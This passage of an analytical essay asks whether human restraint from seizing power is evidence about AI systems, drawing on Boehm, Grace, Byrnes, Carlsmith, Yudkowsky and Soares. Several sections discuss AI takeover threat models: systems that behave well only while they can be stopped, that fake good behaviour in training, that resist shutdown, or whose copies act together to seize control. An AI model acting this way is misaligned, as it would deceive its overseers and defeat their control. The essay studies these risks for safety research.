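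The other two-thirds may have held back out of prudence rather than indifference or scruple. *On the Evasion of Executive Term Limits* (Ginsburg, Elkins and Melton, 2011) reports that leaders in consolidated democracies observe term limits "with remarkable frequency". An attempt to evade them there would probably fail and might end in disgrace, so prudence could explain the restraint. But those countries may also choose leaders who respect the rules, which could explain it too.

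Leaders who could easily have stayed in power but chose to leave are better evidence of scruple or indifference to power. George Washington is the usual example. No law prevented him from seeking a third term in 1796, and he would very probably have won it, but he retired. A few such cases show that prudence does not explain all restraint among leaders, though they don't show how common the other reasons are.

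Versteeg and colleagues found that judges mostly approved leaders' attempts to stay in office longer than allowed. The researchers suggest that broad resistance movements might be more effective than courts at stopping such attempts.

### Bands that restrain their strongest members

The anthropologist Christopher Boehm thinks that collective resistance of this kind kept people roughly equal long before there were constitutions. In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), he argues that people in small foraging bands were inclined to dominate others but strongly disliked being dominated themselves. When one man began giving orders or boasting, the others joined forces against him. They might start with gossip and ridicule, then ignore him or move away, and in extreme cases drive him out or kill him. Boehm calls this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the followers together dominate anyone who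 tries to rule them.

If he is right, equality among foragers is weak evidence that they were indifferent to power. A strong hunter may have wanted to rule but kept quiet about it because his neighbours also had weapons and could kill him in his sleep. By combining against him, they made an attempt to rule less likely to succeed and more dangerous if it failed.

But Boehm's account doesn't require most people to want dominance. A band would need such defences even if only one member in twenty wanted it, just as a town needs locks although most of its residents don't steal. Records of what happened to men who overstepped can't show how many others would have liked to dominate. They are better evidence of how much people value not being ruled, which agrees with the psychologists' findings about power and autonomy.

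Later human history also supports the explanation from prudence. Bands could restrain ambitious members only because no one was stronger than all the others together. As populations settled and grew, many came under chiefs and kings. Human nature is unlikely to have changed enough to explain this, but it had probably become harder for followers to leave or to unite against a ruler with storehouses and armed men. Even in an empire, though, very few people ruled, so history mainly shows what an ambitious minority did when nobody could stop them.

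## Whether human wants are unusually bounded and tied to other people

A mathematician who would rather prove theorems would not seek power even if it were easy to take and keep, and neither would a campaign manager who refuses to forge ballots. Their restraint is weak evidence about other agents if their reasons are peculiar to humans, and stronger evidence if most agents with goals would have similar reasons.

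People's wants are often easy to satisfy. People also have many goals at once, plan for them only loosely, and care about each other. Many kinds of agents could have the first three traits, but these restrain an agent much less when power is easy to get. Care for others can restrain people even then, and it is the most likely of the four to be peculiar to humans.

### Wants that can be satisfied

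Many human wants are bounded, meaning that limited resources can satisfy them. A hungry person, for example, wants one dinner. Someone whose wants were all bounded would have little to gain from power beyond a certain point. Machines could have bounded goals too. A designer could ask a machine for a single paperclip, and by the orthogonality thesis even a very intelligent machine could have that as its only goal.

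Bostrom replies, as with the 32 paperclips, that such an agent could still use more resources to become surer that it had succeeded. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of part of his book, an agent that wants only ten paperclips always does better by becoming more certain that there are ten than by stopping. Carlsmith points out that such a machine could lose its paperclip if a takeover failed, but this is a reason for restraint only while failure is possible. If the agent could seize resources at no risk, even a tiny gain in certainty would be a reason to do so.

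But the gain from checking is so small that almost anything else the agent cares about could outweigh it. Suppose an agent has made a paperclip, which it values at 1, but thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it didn't. Each check removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt. The first check is then worth 0.0009, the second is worth 0.00009, and all possible checks together are worth 0.001. If the agent could use the time each check takes to do something else worth 0.0001, it will check once and stop. People nearly always have something better to do, which is presumably why they rarely keep checking the same thing.

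Modest wants can explain why people don't bother to seek power, but not why they would refuse it. If a designer asks an AI agent only to be 99 per cent certain of making a paperclip, the agent has no reason to seize resources once it is that sure, but it also has no reason not to. Similarly, a student who only wants to pass an exam may have no preference between studying and cheating if either would be enough.

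Not all human wants are modest. The researcher Katja Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that in a contest, doing better stays valuable for as long as the opponent keeps competing. Two neighbours who each want a big house may both be satisfied, but not if each wants the biggest house on the street. People commonly want to outrank others, so their wants may be less bounded in this respect than those of a machine that wanted a hundred paperclips.

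### Short lives and near horizons

Grace also argues that an agent has reason to change the world drastically only if it gives enough weight to the distant future. Someone who cares most about winning the timed chess game she is playing shouldn't spend the time gathering resources to improve her play. Gallow's agent that wants milk as soon as possible is in a similar position. Grace observes that people often have goals for years ahead but rarely for a century ahead. Someone who discounted the future by 5 per cent a year would give a benefit ten years away about 60 per cent of its full weight, and one a hundred years away only 0.6 per cent.

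The AI researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein (2022) reply in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that people do have goals that stretch over a century, and that much shorter ones would be dangerous enough. They argue that if a system could take over the world within a year, doing so would very plausibly be the most natural way to achieve a goal a few years off. Similarly, a man of seventy has little reason to begin a thirty-year struggle for power, but his age wouldn't stop him from pressing a button that made him ruler tomorrow. Impatience restrains people partly because gaining power usually takes them so long, so this restraint is again partly due to a lack of opportunity.

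A short life may also help to explain why people keep to their scruples. Suppose the agents in Carlsmith's comparison lived ten times as long and every outcome lasted ten times as long, so that *B*, *W* and *L* were all ten times as large. The general would need an 86 per cent chance of success instead of 91, because he would have more to lose as well as more to gain. The campaign manager, who wouldn't forge ballots at any odds at the original stakes, would now do it if her chance of success were above 27 per cent, because the stakes would grow while her dislike of forging ballots once stayed the same. She would still refuse if her guilt also lasted ten times as long, or if her scruple were a rule that no victory could outweigh.

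### Several goals at once

Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank because a robbery would damage things he values, such as fairness and people's welfare. He admits that he may bend these scruples from time to time, but he wouldn't abandon them even for a very large gain. Having several goals is not enough to explain this restraint, because a thief who loves opera, sailing and good wine has several goals too, and a successful robbery would serve all three.

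Extra goals can increase an agent's need for resources. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. They could settle on red cubes, but if there isn't enough energy for both projects, they become rivals. A single person with both wishes would face the same shortage, and so would have more reason to seek energy than someone with only one.

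How an agent weighs its goals against each other matters more than how many it has. If Thorstad simply added up his money and his fairness, enough money could make up for losing any amount of fairness. Suppose instead that he added their logarithms, so that each further unit of either was worth less to him than the last. If an opportunity would multiply his money by *M* and leave him with a fraction *f* of his fairness, he would take it only when

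log *M* + log *f* > 0, which means *M* > 1/*f*

He would accept a 10 per cent loss of fairness for a little over 11 per cent more money. He would need more than a hundred times as much money to accept a 99 per cent loss, and no amount could make up for losing all fairness. This is quite close to how he describes himself.

An agent can weigh its goals like this without having a human mind. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025), in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, uses logarithms to explain why an AI without human social motives might keep wanting two things and divide its time between them. But such an agent would never have enough of either, because doubling its resources would be worth the same to it whether it started with ten units or ten million. Diminishing returns can therefore keep an agent from sacrificing one of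 its goals entirely, but they won't make it care about people if it doesn't already.

Thorstad uses a similar distinction to describe how bad an agent's goals would have to be for it to accept the disempowerment of humanity. An agent that valued people's drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. An agent that accepted our disempowerment would have to treat it as much less bad than it should (catastrophic underweighting), or value something else so strongly that an achievable amount of it outweighed our disempowerment (rapid swamping). People can have these faults too. For example, a revolutionary may sincerely care about human life and still believe that the society he hopes to build is worth any number of deaths.

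### Loose pursuit of goals

People may hold back from seeking power because they don't pursue any goal very consistently. Grace calls systems "pseudo-agents" if they push towards a goal without maximizing anything. She concludes that all of us are pseudo-agents at best, because always finding the best plan would take more computation than any physical system can do. Even ten options at each of ten steps make ten billion possible plans.

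Pseudo-agents can be more or less like maximizers. Grace's examples range from a thermostat, to one that controls the windows intelligently, to a system that would build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. She suggests that many AI systems could be much less like maximizers than that last system. One might behave like a person trying to make Walmart profitable, planning strategy and forecasting the market without inventing technology to manipulate everybody's brains. Human managers already work like this, and Grace says that, anecdotally, employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who try to advance the company in unforeseen ways.

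Garfinkel observes that people rarely consider murder. Carlsmith replies that murder seldom serves people's goals, which also explains how they could have acquired the habit of not considering it. It makes sense to stop considering an option that is almost always bad. But people can lose such a habit when their circumstances change. Many soldiers who had never thought of killing anyone in civilian life learn to plan attacks in which people will die. All limited agents, not just humans, have to ignore most of the plans open to them. Which plans they ignore depends on what they have learned, so an agent with a different history might routinely consider murder.

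Grace herself does not find the human example very reassuring, because people already seem to her enough like maximizers "to be alarming". She has more hope for weaker pseudo-agents, such as a robot that tidies a house by following a huge number of fixed rules, like moving north whenever it is in the hallway. Such a robot would not tend to look for strange new ways to tidy, and nothing would push it to become more consistent.

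People sometimes try to become more consistent, but they may not succeed. To adapt one of Grace's examples, a shopper might prefer apples to bananas, like bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If she notices that something is wrong with how she ranks oranges and decides to value them the same as pears, her preferences will still be circular.

Jenner and Treutlein answer that the difficulty of a system's objective matters more than how the system works inside. They call a system goal-directed if it brings about some outcome fairly reliably. A system can drive a car from one place to another without being dangerous. But a system that could reliably achieve something humanity as a whole currently can't would, almost by definition, have to find new and strange methods. They think most of those methods would include steps such as acquiring resources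 or manipulating people.

Competition can also make a task harder. An AI system might learn to place advertisements well enough to win an election without being able to do much harm. Winning against a party with an equally good system is more difficult, so both parties will want a more capable one. Jenner and Treutlein accept that a system could in principle reach difficult objectives safely, but they say nobody knows how to build one that would. They also admit that they rely on intuition to judge how difficult an objective must be before this becomes a problem.

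The human case supports part of their answer. People with unusually difficult goals tend to need more power in the wide sense. Nobody could have eradicated smallpox without money, staff and the cooperation of many governments. The campaign's leaders got most of this by agreement and did not have to rule the countries they worked in, although vaccinators in South Asia sometimes used force on people who refused. A difficult goal therefore makes Goal Pursuit likely even for a loose planner. Whether the planner turns to dominance depends on whether other people will cooperate and how much their refusal matters to the planner.

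### Wanting other people's approval

Byrnes expects future AI systems to be ruthless planners, so he needs to explain why people mostly aren't. He proposes an innate drive called Approval Reward. When you and a friend are talking and paying attention to each other, you feel good if she seems pleased and bad if she seems unhappy. Later, you start to feel the same way when she is absent and you imagine what she would think. As a result, people take pride in following social norms even when nobody is watching.

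Byrnes does not think ordinary rewards would have this effect. If a robot's owner secretly pressed a reward button whenever he noticed it following a rule, the robot would learn to want him to notice it following rules. It would have no reason to follow them when he was out of the room.

Byrnes believes that approval also keeps most people working towards distant goals. An eighteen-year-old who takes a chemistry class to become a doctor has never experienced being a doctor, so something has to motivate her now, and Byrnes thinks it is usually the admiration she gets or imagines. Someone saving for a car can likewise feel proud of the plan today and tell her friends about it. If nobody would admire the first step of a plan, people rarely take it and tend to distrust anyone who does. Byrnes's example is "earning to give", taking a highly paid job to donate the money. Most people who hear about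 it assume that the donor really wants the salary and the status. He thinks it has become more common because a community now admires it.

According to Byrnes, this is why ruthless planning seems so strange to us. We learned what to expect of agents from people, nearly all of whom care about approval, so we assume that restraint is natural when it in fact depends on that one drive. If he is right, the frequency form of the objection is weakened. Its third premise would be true, since people would hold back because of what they want, but their wants would be a poor guide to agents that lacked the drive.

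His evidence for the drive is mostly everyday observation and a theory of the brain whose details are partly hypothetical. He estimates that something like 99 per cent of people follow and enforce norms for their own sake, but cites no data for the figure.

Psychologists also disagree about how people come to care about norms. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes a widely held view that people have a mental system dedicated to learning the rules around them, following them and punishing people who break them. In *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes denies that people genetically inherit mechanisms specialized for this, and argues for an explanation from cultural evolution instead. Byrnes's proposal could be right even if Heyes is, because he describes a general drive for approval, not a mechanism for handling rules. But if culture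 accounts for most of people's attachment to norms, other agents might be able to acquire something similar without human genes.

The drive for approval also restrains people from seeking dominance only if the people they admire disapprove of it. Byrnes says the drive leads to status-seeking too, and that nearly everyone can come to adopt any norm with pride. In a court that admired conquerors, a prince might start a war to win approval. One reader of the essay reported feeling proud of acting selfishly after replacing the people whose approval they imagined with a fictional character they chose. This is only an anecdote, but a ruler who hears only from flatterers might change in much the same way.

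People who lack Approval Reward would be a useful comparison, and Byrnes thinks sociopaths largely lack it. When another reader asked why sociopaths would then so often seek dominance or prestige, he answered that the desire for prestige comes mainly from Approval Reward and is very weak in a typical sociopath. He suggested that the desire for dominance comes mainly from a separate drive, which may be strong in some sociopaths. A domineering sociopath may therefore have an additional desire for dominance as well as missing a restraint, so we can't infer from him how an agent without either the desire or the restraint would behave. The sociopaths we hear about are also unlikely to be typical, since others do better by staying out of sight.

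Byrnes thinks the same drive explains why people are willing to let their goals change. Omohundro's chess robot would resist any attempt to interest it in checkers, but people often expect to want different things in twenty years and don't try to prevent it. According to Byrnes, the desires we endorse are roughly those that would impress our friends and idols, who may well admire someone for growing. A person who doesn't insist on keeping her present goals has less use for lasting control over others, though she may still want savings, which will be useful whatever she comes to care about.

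### A powerful person who cares about nobody

In his answer to Barnett, Dung considered a unified and very powerful human agent with no attachment to other people. He said this agent would plausibly try to take control of humanity, and that people might not survive the attempt.

This can't show that care is what restrains people, because nobody has observed an agent like this. Dung's prediction relies on the idea that an agent will take power if power is useful to it and nothing counts against taking it, which is very close to the thesis in dispute. His agent also differs from ordinary people in being unified and very powerful as well as indifferent. To find out what care contributes, we would need to compare agents with the same opportunity:

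| | Ruling is out of reach | Ruling is within easy reach |
|---|---|---|
| Cares about others | Most people | Perhaps George Washington in 1796 |
| Cares about nobody | Most sociopaths | Dung's agent |

The important comparison is between the two agents in the right-hand column, one of which is hypothetical. Some absolute rulers may have come close to caring about nobody, but many of them fought for their thrones, so they probably valued ruling for its own sake.

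Indifference to other people is not enough for a takeover either. An agent with no concern for others may have no scruples to count in *c*, but *W* must still be greater than *B*, even when success is certain. A mathematician who cared about nobody might find ruling a tedious distraction from her theorems. Dung could reply that ruling is tedious mainly for people who attend to their subjects, and that the mathematician could ignore her subjects and just take their computers. She would still need people to grow her food and check her proofs, which would give her a reason to keep them alive but not to leave them free.

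Barnett doubted that care was what mattered. He asked people whether genetically engineered humans, or human minds running on computers, would try to disempower everyone else. Most expected both groups to trade and compromise, even after becoming much more powerful than ordinary people. When others attributed this to the values these groups would share with us, he pointed again to the losses war brings. But his examples don't isolate the effect of care any better than Dung's does, because the people he asked were presumably imagining engineered humans with ordinary human feelings.

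The kind of care an agent has also matters. Someone who cares about other people's welfare but not their freedom may want to rule them for their own good. The students who bought control of a stranger's earnings to raise them did this on a very small scale. Suppose an agent controls all the world's resources and divides them between its own projects and everyone else's welfare. If it values each use by the logarithm of the resources spent on it, and gives other people's welfare 1 per cent of the weight, it will give them 1 per cent of the resources. In a world a thousand times as rich as ours, they would have ten times what people have now, but no say in how the agent used the rest.

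Concern for people's freedom would count against the takeover itself. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano on trying to help creatures who really dislike how we are doing it. Christiano thinks normal people would say we should try a different way. Byrnes agrees and attributes this reaction to the drive for approval. An agent that cared only about the creatures' welfare would keep its method unless their dislike of it did them more harm than the help did them good.

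## Whether the human case carries over to systems built differently

The frequency form of the objection also depends on the premise that capable, goal-directed AI systems will resemble people in holding back from dominance because of what they want. Billions of people are much weaker evidence for this premise than their number suggests, because they all share one evolved design. Their restraint shows that a capable agent can leave power alone, but it shows little about how many kinds of agent would. AI systems that learn from human writing may have more in common with people than an arbitrary agent does, but they lack several of the circumstances that keep people in check.

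### Eight billion people and two cases

Suppose a researcher wants to know how common restraint is among all possible intelligent agents, and she has observed 1,000 people. If they were independent draws from those agents, she could estimate the share to within about 3 percentage points. But people have similar brains, similar hormones and similar childhoods, so they are more like a survey of 1,000 pupils from a single school. When *n* cases all have the same correlation *r* with each other, the variance of their average is

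(σ²/*n*) × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

where σ² is the variance of a single case. The average of *m* independent cases has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With a correlation of *r* = 0.5 between them, 1,000 people are equivalent to 1,000/500.5, or about two, independent cases. Observing more people, even eight billion, would hardly help, because this number can never exceed 1/*r*, which here is two.

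The figure of 0.5 is invented, and nobody knows the real one. Here *r* is the share of the variation in restraint that lies between designs rather than between individuals of the same design. If half of all possible designs produce agents of whom 85 per cent hold back, and the other half produce agents of whom 15 per cent do, *r* is 0.49. A researcher who met only people might find 850 out of 1,000 holding back and have no hint that the other half of the designs existed. She couldn't work out *r* from people alone, because that requires comparing designs. If *r* were only 0.01, her 1,000 people would count as 91 independent cases, which would be a respectable sample.

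One case proves that restraint is possible, which is all the existence form of the objection needs, but two cases are too few to show how common it is. If only half of all designs led to restraint, two independent cases would both show it one time in four. The elephants and orangutans that Zador and LeCun mention add little evidence, because natural selection produced them as well as humans.

The argument so far concerns possible agents in general, but developers won't choose an AI system from these at random. People are poor evidence about minds in general because their traits are correlated. If developers build systems that share those traits in the ways that matter, the human evidence applies to them directly.

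### The only general intelligences anyone can study

In 2022, the AI researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope argued that people are the best available evidence about how an intelligent agent comes to have values, because they are the only general intelligences we know of and each of them forms values by learning within a lifetime. For example, genes can't specify who a person's family will be, yet most people come to value theirs. Some process must lead from crude rewards, such as warmth and food, to care for particular people. Turner and Pope think researchers who want to give AI systems good values should find out how that process works.

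In the discussion that followed, defenders of this view compared it to the invention of flight. The Wright brothers did not need to re-evolve birds to build an aeroplane. No bird can lift a ton, but aeroplanes that rely on the same aerodynamics can lift far more, so the limits of human kindness might not apply to machines. One defender calculated that picking out the kindest person in 1,000 takes about ten bits of selection, since halving the group ten times leaves about one person. He argued that people would not differ in kindness as much as they do if the processes that make them kind had no room for improvement.

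LeCun's argument from the human case requires most people to be unambitious, whereas Turner and Pope could learn from a single kind person if they understood how she became kind. But they conclude only that someone who worked out how people acquire restraint might be able to build restrained systems, not that systems will turn out that way by default. Byrnes takes a similar position in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He reasons that if people can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AI systems probably can too, but they would need good prosocial motivations, and nobody yet knows what code would produce them.

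One reader doubted that human mechanisms would work in a much more powerful agent. He pointed out that people have roughly similar amounts of power, and that they treat animals, which have much less, much worse than they treat each other. He wouldn't expect kindness from someone who had held absolute power since birth and learned that she could end any conflict by destroying her opponents. Others replied that vegans care about animals, that many people love their pets, and that parents have enormous power over small children and mostly use it well.

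These examples show that an agent can care about much weaker agents. They give less support to the claim that such care is common, because most people eat meat. A critic who uses most people's behaviour to predict how AI systems will treat us has to explain why the relevant comparison is how people treat their neighbours rather than how they treat chickens.

Another answer to the doubtful reader was that he was reasoning by analogy. This defender argued that until someone can explain step by step how people come to care about others, nobody can be confident that the process would fail in a superintelligent machine. That seems right, but nobody can be confident that it would succeed either.

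In the discussion, one reader said that when others present a general theory of intelligent agents, he often wants to ask whether it could describe a human being, and he thinks it often couldn't. For example, a theory that capable agents deceive whenever it benefits them would be wrong about people, who could deceive each other much more than they do. This is a useful test, and like Barnett's argument from history, it doesn't assume that AI systems will resemble people. However, it can only refute theories about all intelligent agents, not theories about AI systems alone.

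### What evolution explains

Zador and LeCun, who trace the human urge to dominate to natural selection, think the difference between people and AI systems is reassuring. They argue in Scientific American that intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain dominance and so reproduce, which is why we tend to confuse being intelligent with wanting to dominate. They say AI systems had no need to evolve even a survival instinct, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals we give it.

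In his 2021 report, Carlsmith noted a possible tension between arguing that people don't seek much power and arguing that evolution made them seek it. But both may be true if evolution gave people a taste for dominance and most of them hold back anyway. In that case, an AI system without the taste should hold back even more readily.

This is probably the best version of the argument, but it assumes that evolution produced only a taste for power and not the restraint on it. Affection for children, the desire for approval and the fear of angry neighbours plausibly have evolutionary origins as well. A system that wasn't shaped by natural selection might therefore lack both the taste for power and the motives that restrain it in people. People have both, so we can't learn from observing them how an agent with neither would behave.

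Carlsmith also complained that some versions of the evolutionary objection do not address the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, which is based on the usefulness of power, not on human behaviour. Some training methods also resemble natural selection more than Zador and LeCun acknowledge. Carlsmith's examples are simulated worlds in which many agents compete, and the league in which DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, against rival versions of itself.

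He took a stronger version of the objection more seriously. Developers can try to make AI systems unambitious, whereas human evolution was not directed at that goal and often favoured the ambitious. If developers penalize every attempt to gain unauthorized control, it may not be very hard to produce systems that don't seek power in the situations they will face. Dog breeders, for example, made the descendants of wolves fairly safe around children without any theory of the canine mind.

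A breeder can see which puppies bite, but developers may not see everything that matters. Carlsmith describes a system that was trained on human ratings to grasp an object and instead learned to move its hand so that it only appeared to the human to be grasping. Even when the ratings are accurate, a system can learn the wrong lesson. If every maze in training has a green arrow at the exit, a system may learn to look for green arrows, and it will then go to the wrong place when the arrow is elsewhere. In an experiment that Carlsmith recounts from a book by Brian Christian, simulated creatures evolved among trees where they could hide from predators. They became so attached to the trees that, once past the age of reproduction, they would starve rather than leave.

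Testing can select against imprudence without removing every system that wants control. Suppose developers have 1,000 candidate systems. Of these, 300 have no wish to gain control, 500 try to gain it whenever it would be useful, and 200 would try only if they judged that nobody could stop them. Testing removes the 500, which raises the share of systems with no wish for control from 30 to 60 per cent. More tests of the same kind won't raise it further, because the other 200 behave well whenever someone could stop them. Training adjusts one system gradually instead of selecting among many, but it also can't distinguish a system with no wish for control from one that behaves well only while someone could stop it.

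In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith argues that developers first have to make a system follow instructions in situations where it could do no great harm. They also have to prevent it from faking good behaviour, since that would spoil their evidence about what it would do elsewhere. He thinks that achieving both would make it much easier to ensure that the system also follows instructions when it could do great harm, though something new about those situations could still disrupt its behaviour. We face a similar problem in judging people. Someone's conduct as a junior official is some evidence of how she would behave as president, but the presidency brings temptations that the junior post did not.

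### Minds that training grows

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expect AI systems to resemble people very little. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith summarizes the central argument of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) roughly as follows:

1. Anything like current techniques will produce AI systems with a complex tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to well-rewarded behaviour in training.
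2. What such a system would most want is a world that has almost no value by human standards.
3. A superintelligent system of this kind will be able to take over the world and reshape it to fit its drives.
4. So if we build superintelligence with such techniques, it will do this.

One common comparison is with natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes. But people ended up wanting things that merely went along with that, such as sex and status, and many use contraception.

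Yudkowsky has argued elsewhere that training corrects beliefs more reliably than it corrects wants. A false belief leads to bad predictions, and training changes whatever produced them, but a system with unintended wants may still do everything its developers reward, so nothing in training reveals the fault. Children's unintended wants are somewhat more likely to be corrected, because when a child wants to run everybody else's games, the other children soon object, and they keep objecting where no parent is watching. An AI system's developers have to supply those objections themselves.

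If the first step is right, ordinary human restraint is poor evidence about AI. But humans also give us reason not to conclude too quickly that a system with a tangle of drives would take over. Human behaviour also comes from a tangle of drives, as Carlsmith points out, and natural selection did not produce agents whose aim was to spread their genes. Yet most people leave their neighbours alone. For Yudkowsky and Soares, much of their argument therefore rests on the third step, that a superintelligent system could get what it most wants, which most people have never been able to do.

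Carlsmith isn't sure about the first step. Natural selection could not have made people care directly about genetic fitness, because until recently nobody had the concept. AI developers first train a system on a vast amount of human writing, so it has to understand concepts like honesty and helpfulness long before its training is finished. It could understand them without caring about them, but having the concepts early makes it more likely that its motivations will be built around them.

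He also thinks fairly basic training methods have worked better than we would expect if AI systems had very alien minds. They have produced good behaviour in the situations covered by training and, to a fair degree, in new ones. He accuses some people who worry about AI of counting the evidence on only one side. They treated the disturbing conversations people had with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, as a sign that alignment is hard, but they don't treat the shortage of similar episodes as a sign that it is easy. The same complaint applies to evidence about people. Anyone who cites Napoleon in support of instrumental convergence should also count the millions of Frenchmen who never tried to rule France as evidence against it.

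In his November 2025 essay, Carlsmith wrote that AI systems caught deceiving people or resisting shutdown had mostly done so for goals a person could understand, such as finishing a task. He had seen no especially worrying case of a system going rogue for a strange, long-term goal of its own, though he warned that this could change fast. But understandable goals can also lead to power-seeking, as Omohundro argued with his example of a chess robot. Evidence that AI systems have human-like goals therefore counts against the idea that their minds are alien, but it is much weaker evidence that they won't seek power.

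### What restrains people, and what would restrain a machine

Even an AI system that wanted roughly what a person wants would be in a very different position. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, write that AI systems act at a pace and scale that make them hard to supervise, and that social norms and institutions do not constrain them. Some of the differences could make them less restrained than people, and others could work in either direction:

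| | People | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Peers | A few others together can usually overpower anyone | Some may far surpass the people who oversee them, though other AI systems may match them |
| Body and life | One of each | Many copies can run at once |
| Punishment | Most fear prison, poverty and death | Shutdown and retraining matter only to a system that wants to avoid them |
| Approval | Nearly everyone wants it | Training rewards what people approve of, which may or may not create a wish for approval |
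| Speed | Gaining great power usually takes years | A system may act faster than people can respond |
| Source of values | Evolved drives and upbringing | Human writing, then whatever developers reward |

Rough equality of power restrains people because even a would-be tyrant is vulnerable to others, if only while asleep. It may also have shaped people's scruples. In the discussion of Turner and Pope's argument, one reader suggested that strong people support protections for the weak partly because they might become weak themselves. Suppose the protections leave a woman 1 unit worse off each year she is healthy, but would make her 50 units better off if she fell seriously ill. If her chance of falling ill is 5 per cent, she gains 2.5 units on average and loses a little under 1. If it is 0.1 per cent, she gains only 0.05 and has no selfish reason to support the protections. The reader thought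 such bargains could lead to a general norm that everyone has equal worth, which then extends to people who never had any bargaining power. A very powerful AI system would not need such a bargain, so although it might learn the norm from human writing, it would have to value the norm for its own sake.

One of the main obstacles to seizing power is that nobody can do it alone, and copying weakens that obstacle. Suppose a coup needs ten officers, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of joining. The chance that all ten join is 1 in 10 billion. If the officers were copies of one system and would all decide alike, it would be 1 in 10. Eight billion people counted as two cases for the same reason. A million copies of one system are close to a single case, so in a given situation either nearly all of them will overstep or nearly none will.

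The similarity between copies is also useful, because developers who test one copy thoroughly learn about all of them. An army can't learn much about its other generals by interviewing one. In practice, the copies would have different instructions and information, so they wouldn't always decide alike, and both the danger and the advantage would be somewhat smaller.

Copies also change the consequences of failure. If operators delete one copy, others with the same goals may carry on. The general in Carlsmith's comparison needed a 91 per cent chance of success because he would be shot if his coup failed. If failure left him almost as well off as staying loyal, with a payoff of 90 instead of −200, he would need only a 50 per cent chance. On the other hand, governments don't usually arrest everyone who resembles a failed plotter, whereas a developer who caught one copy trying to gain control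 would have good reason to shut down all the others.

Punishment poses a problem for Zador and LeCun. A system with no survival instinct has no innate fear of being switched off, so the threat of shutdown would deter it only if it wanted to keep running to achieve its goals. That is the tendency Omohundro and Bostrom predict, and it may also lead the system to resist being shut down. Without this instrumental reason to survive, the system won't resist, but threats won't deter it either.

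People hardly notice that slowness restrains them, and a faster system would lack that restraint. A politician who wants to rule for life usually has to spend years gathering supporters, and her opponents use those years to organize. If a system could do the same work in a week, its opponents would have no time to organize.

It is harder to judge whether the desire for approval carries over. Byrnes's example of the secret reward button suggests that a system might learn to want the signs of approval without wanting to deserve it. The robot hand that only seemed to grasp is a small example of this. But people's desire for approval also begins with rewards from others, and many people somehow end up wanting to behave well even when no one is watching.

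The best reason to think the human case carries over is that AI systems are trained on human writing. A system that learned to behave like a typical person could acquire that person's restraint without having a body, peers or a fear of prison. But it might also learn to respond to opportunity as people do. A system that faithfully imitated a president, for example, might leave office on time or might ask a friendly court for another term. Human writing records conquests and swindles as well as kindness, and the people it describes mostly behave as they do because they have rough equals who can punish them.

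### How human-like a safe system has to be

For much of his 2025 essay, Carlsmith grants Yudkowsky and Soares that AI motivations will be somewhat alien. He also grants that if a system pursues even slightly wrong long-term goals with extreme force, the result will be almost worthless by human standards. He denies that disaster follows, because developers don't have to build a system with goals of that kind.

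Carlsmith's argument depends on a distinction from Yudkowsky. A "sovereign" AI would have values so good that we could let it shape the future without ever correcting it. A "corrigible" AI has imperfect values but still doesn't go rogue. A sovereign's goals would have to be exactly right, but Carlsmith thinks a corrigible system can be much stranger, as long as it follows instructions and rejects any option to seize control that it actually encounters. People show that an agent can have imperfect values without going rogue. They don't share each other's values exactly, and they will resist being killed or brainwashed, but they aren't currently trying to kill everybody else.

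He compares such a system with a program that sorts photographs. The program may classify cats in a way no person would, and small changes to an image that would not fool a person can trick it, but it can still be reliable enough to use. Similarly, an AI system might refuse to take power through a process quite unlike a human conscience. It would still need something that works as a scruple, applied to actions rather than long-term outcomes.

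Carlsmith similarly argued in 2021 that it has quite often been wrong to assume machines will need a certain ability for a task because people use it. For instance, it was unclear whether AlphaStar used high-level planning to play StarCraft, though one might have expected a program to need it. If machines can do human tasks without human methods, perhaps they can also be restrained without guilt, pride or a wish to be liked.

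Carlsmith admits that this leaves serious problems. A system that has some long-term goals as well as scruples may look for the nearest plan that doesn't violate its scruples, much as some presidents turned to the courts to get around term limits. Alien motivations would also make it harder to predict how a scruple will apply in a new case. We can usually guess what an honest accountant will do when offered an unfamiliar kind of bribe, because we share most of her ideas about bribery. Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange, smarter-than-human systems to turn down power, and hopes to do so only briefly, while they help researchers find something better. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that a corrigible system is the better first goal, but they expect that attempt to fail too. Carlsmith was about to join Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, when he published the essay, and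 he stressed that he was speaking only for himself.

If he is right, AI systems might be safe even if the last premise of the frequency argument is false and they hardly resemble people. Their safety would then depend on engineering, as it does in LeCun's account.

### The dispute over Amodei's essay

The human counterexample came up again in early 2026, after Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, published his essay "The Adolescence of Technology" on 26 January. In it, he warned that humanity would soon have almost unimaginable power without clearly being ready to use it (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*). Amodei thinks a moderate version of the danger from power-seeking AI is real, but he rejects the view that such systems will inevitably destroy humanity. He writes that proponents of this view mistake a vague argument about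 incentives for a proof, and that they assume an AI system must pursue one narrow goal with complete consistency. Anthropic's researchers, he says, have found their models to be psychologically much more complicated.

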